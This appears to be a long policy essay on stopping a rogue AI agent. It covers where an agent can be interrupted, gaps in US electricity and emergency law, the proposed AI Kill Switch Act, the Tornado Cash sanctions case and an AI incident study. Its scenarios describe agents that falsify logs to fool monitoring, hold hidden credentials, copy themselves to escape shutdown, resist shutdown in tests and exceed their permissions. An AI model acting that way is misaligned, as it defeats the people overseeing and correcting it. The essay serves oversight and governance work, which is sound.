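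## Cutting an AI system off from computing, networks or power

Hugging Face shut OpenAI's agents out of its systems in July 2026, but the test that had produced them kept running at OpenAI. To stop an agent rather than just shut it out, someone has to act on the machines where it runs. Those machines may be in a data center far from the systems under attack, and the data center's operators may not know about the attack.

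Powerful AI systems run across many computers at once, so there is "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

### Where someone can stop an agent

An AI agent has two main parts: a model that produces text, including requests for actions, and an ordinary computer program that carries out those requests. In Perez's example, the model can only produce a request to send an email, and nothing is sent unless the program that holds the email account acts on it. Engineers can therefore stop the program by conventional means, such as closing an account, whatever the model produces. But the two parts usually run on different firms' servers, and either can keep running when the other stops.

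Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), sets out six escalating responses, from monitoring to cutting off electricity. Monitoring fails if the agent hides its activity or nobody watches carefully. The table combines the two accounts.

| Where to act | Who controls it | What can survive or go wrong |
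|---|---|---|
| The agent's accounts and tools | The firm that deployed the agent, and its cloud provider | The agent may hold credentials nobody knows about, or switch to another tool |
| The model | Its developer | Other systems may carry out instructions already sent, and copies may run on machines the developer does not control |
| The program's server | The deploying firm or its cloud provider | Someone, or the agent, can restart the program elsewhere |
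| The model's servers and the building around them | The developer and the data center operator | The program keeps running, and the building's operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Network connections | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and the data center operator | One missed connection may be enough for the agent |
| The processors | Chip makers or a regulator | Export controls govern who may buy chips, but do not switch off chips in use |
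| The electricity supply | The utility, the grid operator or the data center | Backup power may keep the site running, and the agent may use computers abroad |

Stopping an agent at any of these places does not reverse what it has already done, such as sending messages, making payments or changing records. The July incident added another place to the list, a shared store of software components that OpenAI's agents were supposed to read but not modify. The agents had coordinated through this store, so closing it could have disrupted the group without stopping any single agent.

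The places near the top of the table allow the most precise action. Revoking one account affects one agent, whereas cutting off a building affects every customer with machines inside. AI companies have so far concentrated on the more precise measures. After the July incident, OpenAI said it was aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. Such procedures could save hours, but only on systems that OpenAI runs.

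Controls inside the processors could be precise and hard to evade. Under several proposals that Perez describes, a chip would stop working unless its manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed its authorization. The machine would then stop if officials did nothing, but they would still need good evidence to decide whether to renew. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives controls of this kind its lowest rating for technical readiness, meaning that no working prototype existed, and gives its highest rating to controls that act on a whole data center. A government facing an emergency soon would probably have to act on the building, its cables or its power supply.

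### The scenario in the Brown report

Colgan and colleagues ask when a government would need to cut an AI system's electricity and whether American officials could do it. They consider a moderately dangerous system that no developer can shut down, running on hardware that officials can identify. They exclude a civilizational emergency, in which officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles.

In one example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading AI model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space at a data center. The license limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the model's developer no control over the finished agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new credentials under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a complete list of its access. It extracts payments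 disguised as consulting fees and sends the firm false logs so that its monitoring shows nothing wrong.

Each detail rules out one of the less drastic responses. Monitoring fails because the logs are false, and revoking the agent's access fails because it has extra credentials. Anthropic withdrew two of its models in June, but the developer here cannot do the same because this copy runs on someone else's machines.

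Colgan and colleagues argue that these failures are connected, so many happening at once is less unlikely than it may seem. A developer might be unwilling or unable to act, or might be compromised, or the people responsible might not agree in time that they had lost control. A capable agent could cause all of these failures by deceiving or coercing people and by falsifying what they see.

This reply is persuasive for a very capable agent, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the scenario. An agent that could outmaneuver its developer, its deployer and the data center would probably also try to copy itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues assume that it cannot do so quickly, though they acknowledge in a footnote that some agents apparently can. Their scenario therefore covers a fairly narrow range of agents, those skilled enough to defeat the gentler responses but unable to copy themselves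 elsewhere quickly. That range might still include some of the first dangerous agents that governments face.

### Why American law offers no fast route

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. They identify five ways an order to do so could fail, including difficulty finding the machines, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties.

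Finding the machines is hard because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could train it. Barnett and colleagues say that authorities must know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. They consider tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centers technically ready, but both would have to start well before an emergency.

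According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), cutting power to an AI system would be legally difficult because the rules do not anticipate an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, or the possibility that software acting by itself in one building could harm people thousands of miles away.

Federal emergency powers over electricity do little to fill the gap. Section 215A of the Federal Power Act comes closest, because the agent in the Brown example has broken into utilities, so a president might find that it threatened the grid. The section would be hard to use if the agent had robbed only hospitals. A utility generally has a duty to serve its customers and would want a clear legal order before disconnecting one.

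If the firms involved won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think going to court is the realistic option. A judge could order the data center's operator to shut down the machines, but Heatmap News reports that the process could give an AI agent time to copy itself. The 2021 warrant for the hacked Exchange servers took effect within days, which is fast for a court, but software can act much faster.

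The lack of a fast legal route matters less if the data center's operator is willing to help. Most operators have little reason to protect a tenant whose software is robbing hospitals, and their contracts may let them suspend service. Cutting off the system is harder when an honest operator doubts the evidence, perhaps because the tenant insists its logs look normal. A power to compel the operator would be most useful then, and officials would need evidence from the victims to justify using it.

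### Backup generators and private power plants

Data centers have batteries and generators to survive power failures. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which this equipment kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection, and they call cutting grid power a weak backstop at best.

In July 2024 and again in February 2025, faults on high-voltage lines led dozens of data centers in Northern Virginia, which has an exceptional concentration of them, to switch to backup power almost simultaneously. ZURB's newsletter item *the grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* describes a larger event outside Washington in which 3.1 gigawatts of demand left the grid in about 30 seconds. Lights flickered as far away as Chicago, and the grid took 11 minutes to settle. An official who abruptly disconnected several large data centers could therefore disturb the electricity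 supply of millions of people while the computers kept running on backup power.

Backup power can keep data centers running for days. Gottlieb, in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, cites Virginia's environment department on an outage that left data centers on backup power from late June into early July. Officials could block fuel deliveries and wait, or send people to turn off the generators. But anyone who can get into the building to turn off the generators can probably turn off the servers too, which would be faster.

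Some future data centers may not use the grid at all. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes plans for two such sites in West Texas that would burn natural gas. Amazon's would have a capacity of 7.6 gigawatts, and Microsoft is developing one of about 2 gigawatts with the oil company Chevron. To cut power to either site, a government would have to stop its gas supply or take control of its power plant.

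Recent efforts to make data centers use less grid power would not help much either, because their purpose is to free electricity for other people:

- In July 2026 the Energy Department told data centers on the East Coast to run on backup generators during a heat wave, as reported by Hale (2026), in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*.
- In October, federal regulators rejected a plan to give data centers more of the burden of grid shortages, according to Kyrylenko (2026), in *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency*.
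- In November, OpenAI promised to reduce electricity use in grid emergencies at the American campuses it develops directly, according to Geman (2026), in *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*.

A data center that switches to its generators does what the Energy Department asked in July, and its computers never stop.

Texas has gone further with Senate Bill 6, which became law in 2025. It requires new electricity users with a demand of 75 megawatts or more to have equipment that allows them to be disconnected when power cuts are needed to prevent a wider collapse. The law shows that a legislature can make large users prepare for disconnection before they connect. But it applies to electricity shortages, whatever the computers are doing, and it also lets the grid operator tell large users to switch to their own generators. To use the same equipment against an AI system, Texas would need a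 different trigger and a way to stop the system from running on those generators.

### When cutting the power would help

Unlike measures that work through software, a power cut needs no password, so an agent that has locked out its operators cannot refuse it. Large models also need a lot of specialized hardware, which is hard to move and uses enough electricity to attract attention. If officials know which building houses the system, and the system cannot leave, cutting the power can support other measures by limiting how long the machines can run and giving a reluctant operator a reason to cooperate.

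Cutting the power would work best after officials have closed the network connections, because the switch to generators might otherwise alert the agent while it still had time to copy itself. Officials would then need people at the site to shut off the backup power. If possible, they should save the system's records before the machines stop. Perez warns that a sudden loss of power can damage the logs investigators need to reconstruct events.

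Gruetzemacher supports this kind of graduated approach. For an AI system that works against its operators, he proposes starting with closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems. If those fail, governments would shut down networks and deny the system computing power. They would shut down electricity and other critical infrastructure only to prevent an existential disaster. For accidents, such as automated systems that interact too fast for people to intervene, he prefers automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. Engineers can install these in advance with fairly little political difficulty.

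In version C of the captured control center, investigators might trace the agent to a data center in the region that the control center serves. Normally the grid's staff could help disconnect the building remotely, but the agent holds the credentials for the switches and could block or reverse the command. A crew would have to open the switches by hand at the substation and lock them so that nobody could close them remotely. The data center's own operator could probably shut down the machines sooner.

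### Copies and computers abroad

All of this assumes that the agent stays where it is. Colgan and colleagues accept that a power cut is unlikely to work if the agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Their study covers only American authority and facilities that run leading American models, and it leaves out international coordination and controls built into the models themselves.

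An agent's program is easier to move than the model it uses. The program may be small enough to run on almost any rented server, but if it relies on a commercial model, the model's developer can still cut it off. An agent with its own copy of a large model needs suitable processors wherever it runs. Investigators who found one copy of an agent would therefore need to know which kind it was before deciding whether to contact an AI company or look for more hardware.

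If copies are running in several countries, no single government can order all of them to stop. The Conficker worm, which began to spread in November 2008, led to an early attempt at voluntary cooperation. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organizations that manage domain names worked together to contain it. One participant said the group could not force its members to do anything, because they would quit. Perez doubts that governments can rely on such goodwill for AI. None of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed requires the firms behind a single agent to help one another stop it.

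If an AI agent has copies running at two sites, cutting the electricity to one may still halve the agent's computing power, which could slow it down. The benefit may not last long, though, if the remaining copy can rent more machines.

### Proposed powers to order a stop

Current laws give governments little help with the stopping points in the lower half of the table. Perez found that no instrument in force covers the servers an agent runs on, the processors or the power supply.

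In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which had not become law when Perez reviewed it in October. He describes it as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system. The German broadcaster DW explains that the company would disable or slow down technical processes, so the bill does not involve a physical switch.

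The bill would apply to developers above a threshold of computing power and revenue. They would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end a user's access, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut down the whole system. After a serious incident, the secretary of homeland security could order proportionate action. The developer would have to preserve the model and records of its activity.

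Perez proposes a broader emergency power, directed at the companies that supply the infrastructure an agent depends on.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Perez's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident, as the bill defines it, that has already happened | A need to prevent serious and imminent harm |
| Addressee | The company that operates the AI system | Computing providers, companies that host models, and the gateways that connect agents to tools |
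| Time limit on the order | None | A short period, renewable if the agency shows a fresh need |
| Review | A request for reconsideration within 48 hours, a decision within five days, and review by a federal appeals court within 60 days | Prompt review |
| Restarting the system | No conditions | Conditions in the order, with a named body to certify that the company has met them |

Under the bill, a company would have to comply while its request for reconsideration was pending. That would allow a system to be stopped quickly, but without a time limit, a harmless one could stay switched off for months.

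The Brown scenario shows a bigger weakness in the bill, which is its choice of who receives the secretary's orders. The model's original developer might be large enough for the bill to cover, but it doesn't control the agent. The mid-sized firm that adapted the model might be too small. Even if the bill did cover that firm, the order would go to a company whose own monitoring showed nothing wrong. Perez's version would let the government order the data center to act instead. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. This criticism is only partly fair to the bill, which requires companies to build the means to stop their own systems.

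California legislators had already tried to extend the duty beyond developers with S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required some operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut them down. It would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, as it could if a grid operator or hospital had come to depend on the model.

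Two Asian countries have powers in force:

- South Korea lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The request can go to developers, providers or users, who must comply unless they have good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because no particular agency is responsible for preparing to use it.
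- Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, lets the authorities require a system's suspension or recall after a serious incident. For systems that were already running when the law took effect, a transitional rule lets them act on a risk of serious harm, without waiting for an incident.

The Korean trigger and Vietnam's transitional rule have an advantage over the American bill because they would let officials act before the damage was done, but officials would have to act on less evidence.

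Any power to stop AI systems gives attackers a new target. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues against the bill on the ground that the switch would itself be dangerous. The title overstates the case, but the risk of impersonation is real. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's. If hospitals or power companies relied on a model, an attacker who forged an official order could shut down their services without breaking into their systems. A workable law would therefore have to specify how a company checks that an order is genuine, and keep that check outside the agent's control.

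### Worldwide options

If an AI agent had spread across the world, a government might consider measures that affect every computer within a large area. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialized "tool AI" built to counter the agent. Vermeer chose measures that one country could, in principle, carry out alone and quickly, but each has serious practical problems.

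A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces a pulse that can damage electronics and power lines over a wide area. An American test over the Pacific in 1962 put out streetlights in Hawaii, well over a thousand kilometers away. Attacking a worldwide AI system this way would require many explosions, some of them over other countries, whose governments might take them for the start of a nuclear war. The damage would be unpredictable, because shielded or disconnected equipment might survive, possibly including the machines running the AI system. The pulses could also destroy the grid that hospitals and water systems need. Gruetzemacher warns that a large-scale power loss could directly affect life-support equipment.

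A global internet shutdown would do less physical damage, but nobody has the authority to order one, and even national shutdowns have left some connections open. Copies of the agent could keep running on individual machines and reconnect when the network returned. Meanwhile, the people hunting for the copies would lose their own means of communication. Gruetzemacher also expects that losing digital infrastructure could cause a catastrophic breakdown of supply chains.

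Tool AI would cause the least damage if it worked. Gruetzemacher lists a similar idea, "countermeasure AI", among the mildest responses to an AI system that resists control. But the tool would have to find copies of the AI system that were trying to hide, on computers whose owners had not agreed to let the tool in. To keep up with an agent that could spread by itself, the tool might need to spread by itself too, and its makers would then need a reliable way to stop it.

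## Orders that no person can obey

Most ways of stopping an AI agent, from closing its accounts to cutting off its electricity, require someone able and willing to act. A government usually gives that person an order, which assumes that such a person exists.

### The argument in four steps

1. An order works through an addressee, a person or organization that the law can bind and that is able to comply.
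2. Fines and prison do not bind software.
3. An order to stop software must therefore reach a person who controls something the software needs, such as a server, an account or a power line.
4. That person may be unknown, unable to comply, abroad or deceived.

If all four are true, legal authority to stop a piece of software can exist with no one able to carry it out.

The first premise is true of orders, but governments can also act directly. In 2021, for example, the FBI cleaned hacked Exchange servers itself. Its agents still needed a way into the machines, so a government employee who acts directly faces the same practical problem as the person who would have received the order.

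The second premise is hard to dispute for the software of 2026. A penalty changes behavior when somebody expects to lose something they value. If officials fine the company that runs a program, the company may change the program, but its managers are the ones responding to the fine. Freezing a software agent's bank account might hamper the agent, but only if the bank obeys the order.

The fourth premise covers four separate difficulties:

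- Unknown: courts can address orders to people nobody has identified. In one English case that Perez cites, *AMP v. Persons Unknown* (2011), a judge barred unidentified people from distributing intimate images from a woman's missing phone. Such an order can restrain people who learn of it, but it cannot make a stranger switch off a server tonight.
- Unable: under the EU's AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system takes over the legal duties of its provider. The firm that trained the model may still be running it. As Perez points out, the duty to act can therefore pass to the company less able to stop the system.
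- Abroad: the managers of Nexperia's Chinese unit could have obeyed headquarters, but they refused, and Dutch officials could not reach them.
- Deceived: the firm in the Brown University scenario receives false logs from its own agent, so it might honestly believe that an order to stop was a mistake.

The conclusion is only that this can happen. How often it happens depends largely on the third premise, that some person always controls something the software needs.

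### Code without an owner

Tornado Cash is the strongest counterexample to that assumption. It is a "mixer", a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Its main programs run on Ethereum, a public ledger maintained by thousands of independent computers. A user sends a fixed sum, such as 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), to a shared pool and receives a password. Anyone with the password can later withdraw the same sum to a different address. The more people use the pool, the harder it is to match deposits with withdrawals.

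The programs that run the pools are "smart contracts", which are stored on the ledger and carry out transactions automatically. The developers could change them until 2020, when they gave up that ability in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. At least 20 of the contracts can no longer be altered or removed by anyone, including the developers.

On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury put the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, saying that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion. North Korean hackers were among its users. The listing prohibited dealings with the service's website and 37 smart contracts. Six users sued, including one who had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers.

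The Treasury relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows the president to block "any property" in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Don Willett (2024) wrote for a federal appeals court that the unchangeable contracts were not property, so the Treasury could not block them. The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, according to 600 Camp's *What is "property"?* (2024). Nobody could own these contracts, because nobody could control them or keep others from using them.

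A lower court had accepted the Treasury's broad definition of property and compared the contracts to vending machines, which also do business without a human present. The appeals court answered that a vending machine has an owner, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025). BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* reports that the appeals court also held that the lower court should not have deferred to the Treasury's definition.

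The ruling interprets only one statute, from the 1970s, which Willett suggested Congress might update. It does not protect contracts that someone can still change, including some of Tornado Cash's own. The court also left open whether the Treasury could list Tornado Cash as an organization, according to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*.

The two years before the ruling matter more to the argument about addressees than the ruling does. The sanctions were in force from August 2022, and a court upheld them in August 2023, but the contracts kept running the whole time. Even if the Treasury had won in the appeals court, nobody could have turned the contracts off.

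### What the sanctions still achieved

The sanctions did drive most users away. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that transaction volume fell by about 72%. Other estimates, which cover different measures and periods, range from a 68% fall in incoming funds over the first 30 days to a 97% fall in daily transactions on the main version of the service. The 97% figure comes from Cambridge Judge Business School's *Crypto privacy after sanctions*.

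The sanctions deterred criminals less than other users. TRM Labs reports in *Tornado Cash Volume Dramatically Reduced Post Sanctions* that the mixer's volume fell by close to 85% and that the illicit share of what remained nearly doubled. If both figures are right, the amount of illicit money passing through Tornado Cash still fell by about 70%. TRM Labs also reports that North Korean hackers moved to other mixers, so some of that money went elsewhere.

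The Treasury got these results by pressuring people around the code. Dutch police arrested one developer within days, and American prosecutors later charged two others. Companies that connected users to the service blocked access to it. Brownworth and colleagues found that cooperation weakened with distance from the transaction. Users reacted most, the "builders" who choose which transactions go into each new batch on the ledger reacted less, and the participants who approve the batches reacted least.

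Even so, the network depended on fewer people than its design suggested. After the court upheld the sanctions in 2023, some large builders stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. Two builders then produced more than half of the batches that still contained them. An order to those two would have been useful if officials could identify them and had jurisdiction over them. But a transaction needs only one willing builder, and earlier research that Brownworth and colleagues cite found that refusals by others delayed settlement by only seconds.

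The Treasury did not appeal the 2024 ruling. In its *Notice* (2025), the U.S. Department of the Treasury told the court in Texas that it had removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on March 21, 2025. One developer, Roman Semenov, stayed on the list, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) found from records of three blockchains that activity then recovered only partly. The government could punish Semenov, but he had given up control of the pools in 2020 and could not have closed them to avoid punishment.

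### Servers have owners

The main reply to the argument is that Tornado Cash is a rare exception. Most software runs on servers that somebody owns and accounts that somebody pays for, so the state can nearly always find a person to send an order to. For example, the online black market Hydra lost all its cryptocurrency income after German police seized its servers, according to an analysis by the research firm Chainalysis reported in FXStreet's *Sanctions couldn't pull the plug on Tornado Cash* (2023).

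The reply is especially strong for advanced AI. A mixer does a small, fixed calculation, and Ethereum charges users more for more complicated programs. A large AI model needs an enormous amount of computation on specialized processors, so running one on such a ledger would be impractical. An AI agent could still use an unchangeable contract for something simpler, such as holding money that no bank could freeze.

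Even when an owner exists, they may be of no use in an emergency. The routers that Volt Typhoon used had hundreds of owners, most of whom probably didn't know their equipment was involved. An agent might rent servers under false names or run on hacked ones, and each owner could stop only the copy on their own machine. The realistic worry is that officials won't find enough of the right people in time.

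Whether anyone can obey an order also depends on what the government wants to stop. In version C of the captured control center, the automated agent's servers may be anywhere, but the switches it commands are in known places and belong to known companies that would want control of them back. The government can therefore always address an order about the switches to someone, even when it has no one to address about the agent. But the operator can disconnect the agent only if someone has already installed a way to do it.

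### What stopped AI systems in practice

Perez had two language models classify AI incidents, and the results offer some evidence on whether legal authority or technical means are more often missing. The incidents come from the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms. He used 80 incidents to develop his method and gave the other 1,400 to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each without access to the other's answers. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

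For each incident, the models recorded what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez fixed the questions in advance and registered his rules for resolving disagreements before applying them to the whole collection. He decided many of the hardest cases himself.

Nobody stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80%. In the other 241, the stop came from:

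- a private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product (76);
- a government agency (58);
- a court (41);
- a platform or cloud provider (34);
- an automatic technical cutoff (32).

The models did not classify a single stop as impossible in principle. Among the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have used an existing means in 340 but did not. In the remaining 632, a stop was conceivable but something was missing. That was legal authority in 506 cases and technology in 126, but the balance depended heavily on the kind of incident:

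| | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| **By harm** | | |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |
| **By autonomy** | | |
| Tools that do not act by themselves | 467 | 71 |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agents | 5 | 30 |

The figures for agents are the most relevant to an automated controller, but they cover only 35 incidents. Of the 30 without technical means, 15 involved vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents. The data also end before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

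The overall finding, that the gap is usually legal, is weaker than it looks. Perez instructed the models to count AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases where legal authority was missing. Without those, legal authority was missing in 175 cases and technology in 126, a much smaller lead. Perez acknowledges that a reader could reasonably classify many of the deepfake cases as technical, because there is no reliable way to screen such content in advance.

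The two models gave the same answer about whether AI was central to the harm in 91% of incidents, about what stopped the system in 80%, and about feasibility in 60%. Adjusted for chance, the agreement scores were 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the answers in five.

The database also skews the results because it collects things that went wrong, so a system that somebody quietly stopped before it did harm may never appear in it. The 80% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often people fail to stop dangerous AI. The study is better evidence of how stops happen, and people and institutions made most of the stops in it.

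### What forty instruments require

The study's companion survey covers forty laws, technical standards and company policies that govern AI. Perez found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three of those apply to a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, a South Korean law and Vietnam's AI law. The EU act requires high-risk systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but it gives the button to the person who oversees the system for the company using it and does not allow any public authority to press it.

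Many triggers also depend on the judgment of the company involved. Under the EU act, for example, a company must stop using a high-risk system if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used according to the provider's instructions. The company would have no such reason if an agent had deceived it.

The count of seven out of forty slightly understates the emergency powers in existing law. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which nobody would expect to contain such powers. Perez also left out laws that regulate an older activity in which people now use AI, such as driving. California suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The survey is not meant to cover every country, and it omits the powers over electricity and communications that a government would probably use first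 if an agent captured a grid control center.

### Agents that obey the law

One group of proposals would make the software itself more like an addressee. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue for designing AI agents to obey human laws. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of the idea, explains that such an agent would refuse an illegal action even if it served the person the agent worked for. The idea is modeled on the law on human agents, under which employees are expected to obey the law whatever their employer tells them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, say governments should verify this behavior before entrusting agents with public power.

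Writing the law into an agent is difficult, partly because many laws depend on a person's intent, and it is unclear how to apply intent to software. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that some actions are harmless when people take them but damaging at the speed and scale of AI. For instance, large numbers of agents might learn to get around market manipulation rules written for human traders.

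Law-following agents could help most in version A of the control center, where the owner defies the state. If such agents did much of the work there, they would refuse the owner's unlawful instructions, and the government would have less need to win over the human staff. The agents would need a reliable way to recognize a genuine order.

The idea helps much less in version C. An agent that has seized a control center has presumably broken the law already, so either nobody tried to make it obey the law or the attempt failed. In tests, some AI models have also resisted being shut down. Perez concludes that stopping an agent must depend on controls that it cannot change or get around.

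### A duty to keep a means of stopping

Perez would therefore require every company that controls something an agent depends on to keep a working way to stop the agent, and to use it when ordered. The companies would need a joint plan before the agent went into service, because no single company could stop all of it. This would directly address the problem of orders whose recipients cannot comply. It would help less when the recipients are unknown or abroad, since a criminal who launches an agent will not file a plan.

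Companies might not do this unprompted. *The First Law of Robotics*, by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that society has not rejected them.

For physical equipment under an agent's control, Perez wants a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password or training, like the stop button on an escalator. But people may not use it. In February 2026 a man became trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the button. He later died. The transit authority ran a campaign to remind people about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

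A stop button that anyone could press would be dangerous in a grid control center, where a needless stop might black out a region. California's rules for oil refineries are a better model, because stopping a refinery abruptly can also cause an accident. Under those rules, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but the qualified operator in charge of the unit decides whether to order it. A control center could divide authority the same way, as long as its operators could disconnect the automated system without using the credentials it had captured.

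Perez also proposes delaying some irreversible actions so that someone has time to intervene. For example, a bank might hold a large transfer before completing it. A control center could not safely delay every command to a switch, since some prevent blackouts, but it could delay requests to delete records or lock out its human operators. Such requests are seldom urgent, and an agent trying to keep control would need to make them.

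## Running the hub after the controller is removed

The staff of a control center may disconnect the software that has been running it and then find that they cannot run the center themselves. The order would have removed the unauthorized controller but also stopped the service. A government that expects this result may decide that using its power at all would do too much harm.

Perez imagines an AI agent that manages a country's energy supply and diverts electricity to its own computation, shutting down the desalination plants that provide most of the drinking water. Even after the agent is halted, the plants need several days to regain their capacity, and people have no other supply in the meantime. Real countries do depend this heavily on desalination. In early September 2026, a bloom of cyanobacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity.

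### Escalators, chemical plants and railways

The harm caused by stopping a machine depends partly on the machine. Anyone can stop an escalator at once, which usually makes the riders safer. But Perez notes that an emergency stop can still injure riders, so escalators slow down gradually when there is no emergency.

A chemical plant has to shut down in a set sequence. The running process controls heat, pressure and reactive materials, so cutting the power may cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Trained operators therefore follow a written procedure. Most plants also have an automatic safety system, which closes valves and takes other steps in order when a sensor reading crosses a threshold.

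These safety systems run on software, so an intruder can attack them too. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. A government that orders a plant to shut down safely may be relying on equipment that an intruder already controls.

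Stopping a train requires coordination with the rest of the railway, because another train may be coming up behind. In 1898, London's Metropolitan Railway told the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. On modern trains, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver without applying the brakes, so the driver can continue to a platform where people can get out safely.

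An emergency order can allow for such constraints. When the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it let planes already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing". It lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections that each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

Staff at a grid control center have to coordinate with neighboring grids, because switching off one power line pushes electricity onto others, which may then overload. If the whole region goes dark, they must restart the grid in sequence, because many power plants need electricity from outside before they can produce any.

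### The train at Lac-Mégantic

A machine can also become dangerous after it has stopped. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* describes how this happened in Quebec in July 2013.

A train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil stopped for the night on a slope at Nantes, about seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic. Its engineer set seven hand brakes. The railway's rules required at least nine for a train of that length, and the board concluded that holding the train by hand brakes alone would have taken 17 to 26. The engineer tested the hand brakes with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the train stayed still and the hand brakes seemed sufficient.

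The air brakes needed a compressor, which ran only while a locomotive's engine was on. The engineer had left one engine running, and that engine caught fire after the engineer went off duty. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. The railway sent a track foreman with no background in operating locomotives. Once the fire was out, the foreman and the firefighters discussed the train with a traffic controller and left.

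Air then leaked from the brakes, but too slowly to trigger the automatic brakes on the cars. Just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll, and it reached 65 miles per hour before it derailed near the center of town. The fire and explosions killed 47 people and forced another 2,000 from their homes.

The firefighters had good reason to shut down the burning engine, but nobody at the scene realized that it was also helping to hold the train in place. An automated operator could have similar undocumented functions. Over the years, a grid company might let its software make small corrections that no manual describes, and staff might learn of them only when they stopped.

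### Ukraine, Norsk Hydro and Colonial Pipeline

Three cyberattacks show how companies coped when they lost their usual systems or could no longer trust them.

| | Ukrainian electricity companies, December 2015 | Norsk Hydro, March 2019 | Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Hackers stole credentials and disconnected substations | Hackers locked computer systems across the company | Ransomware got into the company's computer systems |
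| Response | Manual operation | Manual operation in some units, a halt in others | The company shut down its own pipeline |
| Immediate effect | About 225,000 customers lost power, some for as long as six hours | One of five business areas lost much of its output | The pipeline stood idle for several days |
| Later effect | Reduced control two months afterwards | Delays in billing and reporting 17 days afterwards | A proposed fine of $846,300 a year afterwards |

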